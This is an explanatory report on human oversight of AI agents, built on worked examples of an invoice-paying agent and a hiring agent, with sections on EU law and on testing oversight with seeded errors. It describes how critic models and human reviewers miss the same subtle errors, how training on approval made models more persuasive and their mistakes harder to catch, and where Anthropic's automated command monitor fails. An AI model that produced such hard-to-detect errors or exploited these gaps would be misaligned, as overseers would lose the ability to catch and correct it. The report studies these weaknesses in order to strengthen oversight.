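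Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with an AI had outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the AI were less likely to be right. People may have succeeded in the earlier experiment by answering what they already knew and deferring to the AI on the rest, a strategy that would become less useful as models learn more. A company that tests a critic should therefore compare its reviewers' results with those from accepting every output, and look separately at the cases where the agent is wrong.

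### When a model and its critic share blind spots

In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, the same model wrote the answers and the list of questions, so the questions could reflect the same misunderstandings as the answers. Having another company's model write the questions helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, and that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves.

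Suppose a critic catches 70 per cent of an agent's errors and the clerk catches 40 per cent. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 per cent. But suppose half of the errors are obvious and half are subtle, with these detection rates:

| Kind of error | Critic catches | Clerk catches | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 95% | 70% | 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5% |
| Subtle | 45% | 10% | 0.55 × 0.90 = 49.5% |
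| Average | 70% | 40% | 25.5% |

The clerk and the critic each still miss the same share of errors on average, but together they miss over 40 per cent more than the first calculation predicted. Almost all of the missed errors are subtle. The two would miss even more if the clerk checked less carefully whenever the critic found nothing. Anthropic's test of dangerous commands showed a similar overlap between people and the automated check.

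Agreement between the models can also mislead the provider. If the provider trains the agent using the critic's verdict as the reward, training does not discourage errors that the critic cannot detect. The critic then reports fewer errors, but a growing share of those that remain are ones it misses. The same process made Wen and colleagues' models more persuasive, though with a human rater instead of a machine.

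The company can reduce the overlap by giving the critic different evidence and a different question. A critic that reads only the corrected invoice, the purchase order and the agent's explanation will probably accept the second payment of €6,200. If the company also gives it access to the ledger and the mailbox, and tells it to look for any earlier payment that might have settled the same debt, it has a good chance of finding the first payment.

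## Preparing and supporting the overseers

Even if a critic model finds the first payment, the clerk has to decide whether the two invoices represent one debt. She needs to know how suppliers correct invoices, and to have the time and authority to hold the second €6,200 payment while she checks. Her company can provide these through training and the way it organises her job.

### What overseers need to learn

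The clerk first needs to understand accounting. In the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, more skilled programmers fixed more silent errors, but less skilled programmers were no less confident. An overseer may therefore not realize that she lacks the skill for a task, so the company has to check before assigning it to her.

An overseer also needs to know how agents tend to go wrong. Nobody can list every failure, but some kinds recur, and Passi and Singh mention misread goals, wrong assumptions, lost context and badly handled exceptions. She can learn more about them from unfinished work. When an agent completes only 80 per cent of a task, the user has to work out whether the rest is ordinary tidying up or a sign of a deeper problem. Passi and Singh argue that such cases gradually give people a more realistic idea of where an agent will fail.

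Devising a test is a separate skill. The clerk picks a requirement, imagines one way the agent could violate it, and finds a case in which right and wrong behaviour give different results. Suppose the company orders ten boxes at €80 each, only six arrive, and the supplier bills for all ten. An agent that compares the invoice only with the order will propose paying €800, while one that also checks the delivery will propose €480 or ask what to do. A complete delivery would not distinguish the two agents, because both would propose €800.

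Finally, she needs to know when to stop the work, and she shouldn't have to prove that the agent is wrong first. If the documents don't explain a payment, she should hold it. If the agent has acted outside its task, or the same unexplained error appears twice, she should stop the whole run, because other payments may have the same fault.

Some of the overseer's tasks suit a fixed drill. Pausing the agent, cancelling its access to the bank's website and telephoning the bank take the same steps whatever has gone wrong, and she should be able to do them quickly. Diagnosis needs more varied practice, as an experiment with airline pilots illustrates. Twenty pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a simulator for about half an hour. Ten knew which failure was coming and repeated it under the same conditions. The other ten had less warning, and the timing, the wind and the side of the failure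 varied.

The pilots then faced an unfamiliar combination of engine and rudder problems. Nine of the ten with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. The groups did about equally well with a faulty speed reading, which neither had practised. Varied practice seems to have taught the pilots how the aircraft behaves with unequal engine power, rather than how to handle emergencies in general. A clerk would similarly need varied cases about debts, deliveries and corrections, because puzzles from another field might not help her.

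### Whether training helps

Short courses can change how people use AI. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a two-hour workshop in which students predicted whether a prompt would work, judged the model's answer and revised the prompt. Two days later, they managed their use of a language model better in a science exercise than students who had not attended. Two days is too short to show whether the improvement would last through months of routine work.

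*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested training in how to write prompts. Sixty people ranked items in survival scenarios before and after the training, each time first alone and then with an AI assistant. Some of the training dealt with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. After training, the assistant copied people's wrong rankings less often and gave better advice, but errors still spread through the conversations. A clerk can learn to avoid leading questions such as "This is a new bill, isn't it?", but may still get a wrong answer to a neutral question.

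Longer courses don't guarantee protection either. The doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had completed 20 hours of AI training, but those who received flawed advice did worse. All of them had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse still without it.

Telling overseers which errors they missed is promising. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed more silent errors after seeing their first results, though practice may explain the gain. The share of cases in which they tested for a risk specific to the task also rose from 50 to 63 per cent, but that increase could be due to chance. A company could test whether feedback helps by telling half of its reviewers which errors they missed and comparing the two groups on new cases.

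### West Point cadets and the general public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. The public sample came from an earlier nine-country survey and included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Each person used three features, such as tail shape, to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds, each with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most of these, they gave an answer, received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random. The main comparison used the five easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

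Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of these rounds, compared with 3.9 per cent for cadets. Both percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates are 18.2 and 8.3 per cent, based on a statistical model that adjusts for some differences between the groups.

Cadets also responded more than the public to information about the adviser's testing and training. Across AI and human advisers, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that the testing and training had been extensive, and in 4.6 per cent when told that they were still under way. The public's rates were almost the same (11.7 and 11.4 per cent).

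Training is only one possible explanation, because the groups differed in many other ways.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Men | 72% | 43% |
| Education in science or engineering | 59% | 36% |
| Average AI knowledge score, from 0 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

Each question had only two possible answers, so the public's practice score in the last row is little better than guessing. This matters because people who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. The cadets still did better when the statistical model adjusts for practice results, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. It does not adjust for the three years between the surveys or for how the academy selects its students.

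In the same model, people with more AI background were not measurably less likely to follow wrong advice, so there is little support for the idea that AI lessons made the difference. General military training, motivation or selection could also explain the result. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove training was the cause. A stronger test would be to randomly assign some cadets to take an AI course earlier than others.

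They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this probably overstates people's distrust. The AI gave advice in about 45 per cent of all rounds, so the public should have had roughly 702 × 5 × 0.45 = 1,580 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis contains 1,592, which is close to that total, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer and to count people who kept that answer as having rejected the advice.

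### How agents may wear down their overseers' skills

Mitchell and colleagues argue that initial training is not enough, because "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent does the work, people get less practice at gathering evidence and comparing explanations. They get worse at recognising mistakes and rely more on surface signs, such as a fluent summary. Beginners may never acquire these skills.

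Tired overseers could also make the agents worse. If developers train agents on these overseers' approvals, they will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make the next review harder. Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human approval made its mistakes harder to catch, but nobody has shown the whole cycle in a deployed agent.

The most direct evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for some colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The patients were different in the two periods, so other changes could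 have contributed to the drop. The study also measured how well doctors did the task themselves, whereas an overseer has to judge an agent's work.

Other evidence is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but these are weak evidence about whether someone would notice a duplicate payment. In preliminary interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, one of 12 regular AI users said their coding skills were "getting rusty". Much of the other research that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns overreliance, which can happen on a person's first day without any loss of skill. None of these studies tracked the skills of people who oversee agents over months or years, so their argument is plausible but unproven.

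One objection is that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as it works. This difference is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it doesn't show that they can't learn.

### Keeping skills while delegating work

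Delegation also frees time that can go to oversight. A clerk who no longer matches every invoice has more time for difficult cases, and interviewees for *Looks Fine to Me* said AI let them focus their attention elsewhere. But one of them described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. A company that wants better checks has to reserve the saved time for checking.

The organisation also has to decide which skills its overseers need to keep. The clerk may no longer need to type 200 invoices into a ledger, but she still needs to recognise a reissued invoice, a skill she learned through routine work. To stay in practice, she could process ten invoices a week from start to finish without the agent, including some unusual ones. At six minutes each, this would take an hour, and comparing her decisions with the agent's might also expose an error.

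Mitchell and colleagues propose such unaided practice as one remedy. They also propose changes to the interface, which could prompt the reviewer at an important decision to name the assumption the approval depends on, or group related actions so that the reviewer can compare them. They also want training to help people notice when their attention is failing. Noticing may not be enough, since one interviewee for *Looks Fine to Me* knew when they were accepting work too easily and called it "more of a discipline problem".

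Organisational rules depend less on self-control. A company can require breaks, rotate people between tasks, remove targets that reward fast approval, and avoid appointing overseers who benefit when the agent's work is approved. These measures still work after a person's judgement has begun to decline, so they are a sensible complement to training. However, Mitchell and colleagues drew their list from earlier research and their own ideas, and did not test it on people overseeing agents.

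### Time, workload and authority

The number of agents one person can supervise depends on the busiest days. On the ordinary day described earlier, one agent needed 72 minutes of the clerk's time, including the audit sample, so five agents would take six hours. Suppose the number of payments triples at the end of the month, from 8 to 24. Each agent then needs

24 × 5 + 12 × 1 + 20 × 1 = 152 minutes.

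Five agents would need more than twelve and a half hours. If the clerk has six hours for reviews, she can supervise two agents on such a day and have 56 minutes left to investigate problems. The company could add reviewers, spread the payments over several days or use fewer agents. If it only told her to work faster, she would have about two minutes for each payment instead of five.

She also shouldn't spend those six hours on continuous monitoring. Bainbridge's half-hour limit for watching a quiet display is a reason to alternate reviews with other work, though it doesn't translate directly to reading invoices. When reviewers rotate, the next one may not know why a payment is on hold, so a short handover note should state what is unresolved and what evidence would settle it.

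Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who can stop an agent, cancel its credentials, demand a rerun and challenge a result before anyone relies on it. The clerk should be able to pause the agent without asking her manager. A second person could approve the restart, so that pressure to finish by Friday does not fall on her alone. She is unlikely to pause the agent if her manager treats every false alarm as poor performance.

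### Making oversight work tolerable

Overseers with enough time may still find the work unpleasant. In a study by Faas and colleagues, 12 computer scientists and psychologists worked in four groups to oversee an AI system's marking and design an interface for the job. One participant said the familiar layout of the answers had brought back old habits of marking each one. Participants described feeling bored, stressed or useless, and some would have been willing to finish the work in their free time.

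Their designs tried to make the role clearer. Two of the four groups left out an accept-or-reject decision for each answer because it encouraged people to mark everything again. Groups also added filters for important cases, progress bars and reminders to take breaks. A similar design would suit the clerk's audit of a sample, but not irreversible payments, which still need individual decisions.

The purpose of the checks affected how people felt about them. One participant looked for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly and had a better experience than the others in the group. Another looked for undeserved points and felt bad about taking them away. The clerk might similarly find it more satisfying to protect a small supplier from a missed payment than to approve a long list, but the company also needs her to look for overpayments.

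Participants also wanted contact with colleagues. One group designed a "Board of Shame" for strange or funny answers. In an accounts department, a shared collection of strange invoices could make the job less lonely and teach other reviewers what to look for. Some participants wanted the AI to act like a colleague, but Faas et al. warn that a human-like character could increase bias and overreliance.

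Faas and colleagues combined these findings with a theory of work design to produce twelve considerations, including varied tasks, a clear role, useful feedback, some choice of method and a manageable load. Some of these can conflict. For instance, showing overseers how many answers are unchecked gives them feedback, but may push them back into checking everything. The workshops help explain what makes the job frustrating, but they did not measure whether a more satisfying design helps people catch more errors.

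### Blame without the means to prevent harm

One participant in the workshops said that somebody had to be responsible for a grade and "we can't say it is the AI". But the person held responsible may have had little chance to prevent a mistake. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". The person takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

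Suppose the clerk approved the second payment after seeing one line with the supplier's name and €6,200. The company's records would show that she authorised it, but they might not show that the provider had built the agent to identify debts by invoice number, or that the company had given her 30 seconds and no view of the first invoice. In its 2025 announcement of an agent for ChatGPT, OpenAI told users "you're always in control". Passi and Singh criticise the announcement for making the user the responsible party.

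They propose dividing responsibility between the organisations that build agents and those that deploy them. For the accounts department, the division could look like this:

| Need | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing how the agent fails | Explain how it identifies a debt | Test unusual invoices and train the clerk |
| Seeing the evidence | Link each result to the steps behind it | Connect the ledger, mailbox and delivery records |
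| Stopping the work | Build limits and a pause function that work | Set the limits, and give the clerk time and authority |
| Investigating a failure | Supply the logs and correct faults in the product | Keep records, and examine workload as well as her decision |

Passi and Singh recommend that deployers buy a product only if they get access to logs and the right to an independent assessment. Deployers should also define beforehand what counts as an incident. The definition should include a correct result reached by an unacceptable method, such as the analysis that used one fly to represent the whole group, because the same method could give a wrong result next time.

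Under this division, the clerk would still be partly responsible if she had the comparison screen, enough time and the authority to hold the payment, but approved it without reading the supplier's email. If she had only the one-line prompt, disciplining her would not make the next clerk any less likely to approve a duplicate.

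## What European law and standards require

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider and the deployer, much as Passi and Singh recommend, but only for high-risk systems. Article 14 sets out what the provider must enable overseers to do, and Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint suitable people and support them. Neither article applies yet. An amendment in July 2026 set the starting dates at 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

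Suppose the company also uses its invoice agent to help hire a warehouse worker. The agent reads 150 applications, ranks them and drafts rejection emails for a recruiter to send. The software is the same, but the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use and does not list paying suppliers.

### What the provider must make possible

The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Overseers must then be able to do five things:

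| What overseers must be able to do | What this could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | He knows that the agent often misreads foreign qualifications, and can see when it has |
| Remain aware of automation bias | He knows that he will tend to accept the ranking |
| Interpret the output correctly | He knows whether a high score predicts good work or only reflects wording that matches the advert |
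| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | He can interview the applicant in 90th place |
| Intervene or stop the system in a safe state | He can halt the run with no rejections half sent |

Article 14 requires the provider only to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, not to show that they resist it. The doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course still did worse when ChatGPT's advice was flawed. Article 14 also sets no minimum detection rate or review time, and the provider must enable the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

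The article prescribes a procedure only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person's face in camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

### What the deployer must do

The company must assign oversight of the hiring agent to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. It can organise the work as it likes, provided it carries out the measures the provider has specified. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists further duties. The company must keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. If it has reason to think the agent may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must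 suspend the agent and inform the provider and the authorities.

These duties make it harder to use the recruiter as a moral crumple zone, because the company has to equip him for the job. But the company must monitor the agent by following the provider's instructions, which are likely to be least helpful when the task is unusual.

### When a general-purpose system is high-risk

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Article 14 is one of the rules on systems, so it does not require a developer that supplies only a model to design the recruiter's screen. The model's weaknesses still affect what the recruiter needs to see there.

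Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside safety assessment. A system can also be high-risk if it is used in one of eight listed areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The Act exempts some systems in those areas that pose no significant risk, but a system that ranks job applicants is unlikely to qualify.

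Classification depends largely on the intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This works well for a program sold to read mammograms, but users may decide a general-purpose agent's purpose when they type a request.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) try to close this gap. If a provider presents its system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. A sentence in the terms of service excluding recruitment would not help if the provider's advertising showed the agent sorting CVs. A deployer can also take on the provider's duties by changing the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk. For the company's agent, the draft would work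 out roughly like this:

| How the provider presents the agent | What the company uses it for | High-risk? | Who has the provider's duties under Article 14? |
|---|---|---|---|
| For invoices, with hiring clearly excluded | Invoices | No | Nobody |
| For invoices, with hiring clearly excluded | Ranking applicants | Yes | The company |
| For any office work, with no consistent exclusions | Ranking applicants | Yes | The original provider |

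In the second case, the company would have to meet design duties for a product whose model it cannot retrain. It could still build a better screen, restrict the agent's tools and hold the emails until the recruiter has checked them. But it is unclear whether typing a new instruction changes a system's intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility passes between companies.

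Because the classification applies to the system, the agent in the third case would, on a literal reading, be high-risk even when it only pays invoices. A provider could avoid this by excluding hiring everywhere, but the burden would then fall on any customer that ignored the exclusion.

A company can't avoid the rules by leaving the final choice to a person. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that under the draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

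### What changed in July 2026

The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days before that, the EU published an amendment postponing them by 16 months. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The Commission had wanted the rules to start only once it had confirmed that standards were available, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

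Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that stand-alone systems on the market before 2 December 2027 will come under the rules only if their providers substantially modify them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified. Providers of agents often replace the underlying model, so how long the exemption lasts may depend on whether regulators count a new model as a significant change in design.

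The amendment also weakened the duty on AI literacy, which covers all AI systems, including the invoice agent. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support" its development, and under the new text they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Commission had proposed removing the direct duty on companies, but Parliament objected.

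The same company could therefore have to prepare its two overseers differently. Once Article 26 applies, the recruiter must have the competence and training his task requires. If the invoice agent is not high-risk, the company only has to take some measures to support the clerk's AI literacy, and the Act doesn't require it to give her the authority to hold a payment.

### The draft standard on human oversight

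European standards bodies are writing the technical detail that the Act leaves out. If the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers. According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, in any sector.

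DIN, Germany's standards body, published the draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Its contents list for oversight starts with risk scenarios and the time available to react, then covers the choice of measures, cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time, and overloaded overseers. This order suits agents because it starts with what could go wrong and how soon. For the second payment of €6,200, the time to react would be the delay before the bank sends the money.

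The draft groups oversight measures into three categories:

- retrospective review, such as the clerk's month-end check
- intervention after an alert, such as her response when the ledger search finds a similar payment
- continuous monitoring, such as watching the agent's run

The draft does not treat approval before every action as a separate category. It also has separate sections on disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs, and on bringing a system to a safe state. Another section covers testing for automation bias, which goes further than Article 14's requirement of awareness. How much protection the testing adds will depend on what a provider has to do to pass.

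Public comments may have little immediate effect. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European standards organisations responsible for the work, adopted an exceptional procedure to speed up AI standards. If the public enquiry has a positive outcome, they can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. If they do this for prEN 18229-3, a weakness reported in September could remain in the first edition.

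### When a person's involvement is only nominal

Data protection law already applies to the hiring agent. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing, such as an automatic rejection of a job application. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes European guidelines under which an organisation cannot avoid these rules by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than a "token gesture". If the recruiter clicks to send all the rejections without looking at any of the applications, that may not count as human involvement.

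In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published guidance titled *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The guidance calls oversight meaningful when a person's active involvement improves decisions, and effective when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. It covers systems with and without AI and does not offer a legal interpretation.

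Much of the European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) guidance on human oversight deals with mistaken assumptions, including the belief that a decision is not automated if a person makes the final call. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool's recommendation. Where people rely this heavily on a system, the EDPS advises deployers to treat it as if it were acting on its own and to design the oversight accordingly.

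Another mistake is to assume that overseers have authority. In 2020 England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The EDPS also recommends enough time for reviews and fair working conditions, neither of which Article 26 explicitly mentions.

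### Whether the law should prescribe how people oversee

Anthropic argues in its February 2026 study of agents that it is too early to mandate particular forms of oversight. It says a rule requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and thinks the focus should be on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. Its later experiment, in which testers approved 86 per cent of dangerous commands, supports the objection to universal approval, because a company could follow such a rule and still let most of the dangerous actions through.

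Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in avoiding this friction. Its evidence also comes mainly from programming, and it acknowledges that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. Checking is also hard in hiring, because if the recruiter let the agent send rejections and stepped in only when something looked wrong, he might never learn that it had turned away a good applicant.

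But a flexible duty may be easy to satisfy on paper. The EDPS warns that rules based on simplistic assumptions about oversight may leave companies with unclear or insufficiently detailed obligations, which weakens the safeguards. Suppose the company gives its recruiter a stop button, the power to change the ranking and 20 minutes to review it. He is arguably in a position to intervene, but he has only eight seconds for each of the 150 applications. A regulator could easily check whether he approved every rejection, but would find it much harder to judge whether his oversight was effective.

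Article 14 doesn't require approval of every action, so it is closer to Anthropic's position than this dispute might suggest. Its one fixed procedure is for biometric matches, where a decision can seriously harm someone and a second person can check the match by comparing images. Similar reasons support mandatory approval of a job rejection or a large payment, if the overseer has time and independent evidence, but not of the invoice agent's 380 reversible actions a day.

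Lawmakers could also set the conditions for oversight instead of the method. They could require a minimum time for reviewing serious decisions, access to the original documents, and protection for overseers who stop the system. The company could still choose between approvals, alerts and audits, but it would have to show how many known errors its recruiter catches with the method it chose.

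## Testing whether the oversight works

A company that has to show how many known errors its reviewers catch needs a way to measure this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two approaches. An auditor can go through a checklist, with questions such as whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer knows about automation bias. Or the company can have overseers monitor the system for a set period and count how many bad outputs they notice and correctly override. The checklist costs little, but a company could tick every item and still have a clerk who approves the second payment of €6,200. The test measures what the clerk does, but it takes expertise to run and the result may not apply to another office. The paper suggests testing where a checklist leaves doubt. A test is also justified where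 the checklist leaves no doubt if an error could send a bank transfer that nobody can recover.

### Writing down what the oversight should do

The company first has to describe the oversight that it wants to test. The template by Gaube and colleagues has three parts: the task, the oversight of that task, and the process that overseers follow. One of their worked examples is an AI system that scores recorded job interviews. The template records a known weakness, which is that poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English. It then gives the hiring manager a tool that warns of both problems. For the invoice agent, a short version could look like this:

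| Part | Component | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Goal and risks | Pay every debt once; duplicate, missed or fraudulent payments |
| | AI system | Reads email, matches invoices, prepares payments; treats a new invoice number as a new debt |
| | People | Accounts staff who instruct the agent; suppliers who depend on it |
| | Organisation | Monthly accounts close on a fixed date |
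| Oversight | Goal and risks | Stop wrong payments before release; may delay correct ones |
| | Technology | Ledger search and comparison screen; may miss a duplicate if the amount has changed |
| | Personnel | Clerk with authority to hold payments and pause the agent |
| | Organisation | Five minutes per payment; a trained colleague covers absences |
| Process | Monitor | Every payment, plus 20 other actions a day |
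| | Assess risk | Has the company already settled this debt, and how much could it lose? |
| | Decide | One debt, two or "cannot tell", with a reason |
| | Intervene | Release, cancel or hold; pause the agent if an error recurs |

This table covers only real-time oversight. Gaube and colleagues recommend at least two further layers, each with its own entries, for overseers such as the developer and the compliance officer. In the hiring example, filling in the template showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The same could happen here if the clerk assumed that the developer was watching for reissued invoices.

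The template gives the company claims to check, such as whether the clerk really has five minutes per payment, but it does not measure how well the oversight works.

### A test with seeded errors

The company can then test the clerk in five steps:

1. State the harms to prevent and set a pass mark. For example, the clerk must catch at least 80 per cent of wrong payments and reject no more than 5 per cent of correct ones. Setting the mark first matters because almost any arrangement can be defended afterwards as the best available.
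2. Collect realistic errors from incidents, audits and suppliers' complaints.
3. Seed them in normal work, with a safeguard that stops them from causing real harm.
4. Record which errors the clerk catches, which correct payments she rejects, how long she takes and whether her repairs work.
5. Compare the results with no oversight, with automated checks alone, and with both the clerk and the checks.

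Realistic errors are hard to collect. Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real cases, which came from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or somebody had flagged it later. The check missed 17 per cent of them, but only 5.7 per cent of 1,000 generated attempts to leak data. The two sets contained different kinds of action, so realism may not explain the whole gap, but a company that used only generated errors could overestimate how well its oversight works. Real cases are also biased, because a log contains only errors that somebody noticed. To find silent errors for its test, the accounts department would have to reprocess a random sample of old invoices from the original documents.

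Many countries require airports to test baggage screeners with seeded errors. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the method, known as threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners who spot it learn immediately that it was a test. Those whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training. The pictures are not always convincing, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) warn in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that visual artifacts and implausible scenarios could make the method less effective. Similarly, a clerk could learn to recognise planted invoices by their odd formatting.

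In the accounts department, each payment with a planted error can carry a hidden mark so that the payment system discards it even if the clerk approves it. If she is about to phone a supplier, the screen should tell her the payment is a test. Bainbridge feared that operators would stop trusting a computer that failed on purpose. Telling the clerk afterwards which errors the company planted should reduce that risk, because she will know the agent did not make them.

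The test should record corrections separately from detections. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food assistance payments, makes this distinction. In its main scenario, the AI flags 80 per cent of the errors it can detect and reviewers correct 80 per cent of those, so only 64 per cent of the detectable errors are corrected.

The comparison with no oversight shows how many errors the bank or a supplier would have stopped anyway. The comparison with automated checks shows what the clerk adds. Suppose she catches 20 of 50 seeded errors and the ledger search catches 30, including 16 of the errors she caught. Together they catch 34, so she adds only four to what the search finds alone. If their misses were independent, they would catch about 38.

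*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) recommends measuring this joint detection and argues that the errors of AI advisers or auditors are largely uncorrelated with people's lapses of attention. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands gives reason to doubt this, because people did even worse on the commands the automated check had missed. The company should measure the overlap instead of assuming it is small.

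### Sensitivity and strictness

Signal detection theory can show whether an overseer catches more errors because they are more skilled or only because they are more suspicious. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI. It distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error given the same evidence.

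The theory assumes that every payment looks suspicious to some degree. Wrong payments look more suspicious on average, but some look ordinary, and some correct payments look strange. The clerk rejects whatever exceeds her personal threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve for each group, with the same spread, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

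The function z converts a rate into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the clerk cannot tell wrong payments from correct ones at all.

Suppose the test contains 50 seeded errors and 200 correct payments. The clerk catches 20 of the errors (40 per cent) and rejects 10 of the correct payments (5 per cent). Her sensitivity is

d′ = z(0.40) − z(0.05) = −0.25 + 1.64 ≈ 1.4.

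A colleague catches 71 per cent of the errors but rejects 20 per cent of the correct payments. His d′ is also about 1.4, so he is stricter but no better at telling errors from correct payments. If the company counted only caught errors, it would reward him for being suspicious. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, therefore recommends mixing errors with statements that are surprising but true. The clerk's test could include two identical deliveries in one week that the company does have to pay for separately.

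Overall accuracy is misleading too. The entry on signal detection in OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, compares two people in a memory test. One recognises 84 per cent of the faces seen earlier and mistakes 16 per cent of the new faces for old ones. The other has rates of 98 and 50 per cent. With equal numbers of old and new faces, their accuracy is 84 and 74 per cent, yet both have a d′ of 2, meaning they distinguish old faces from new equally well. The formula for d′ does not work for rates of exactly 0 or 100 per cent, which are common in short tests. The usual remedy is a small correction, such as adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials, so that 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11.

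Anthropic's two-stage automated check shows that a less strict reviewer can be better at telling real cases from ordinary actions. The first stage alone caught 93.4 per cent of the 52 real cases and blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions, which gives a d′ of about 2.9. Adding the second stage lowered these rates to 83 and 0.4 per cent but raised d′ to about 3.6. These values are rough because there were only 52 real cases.

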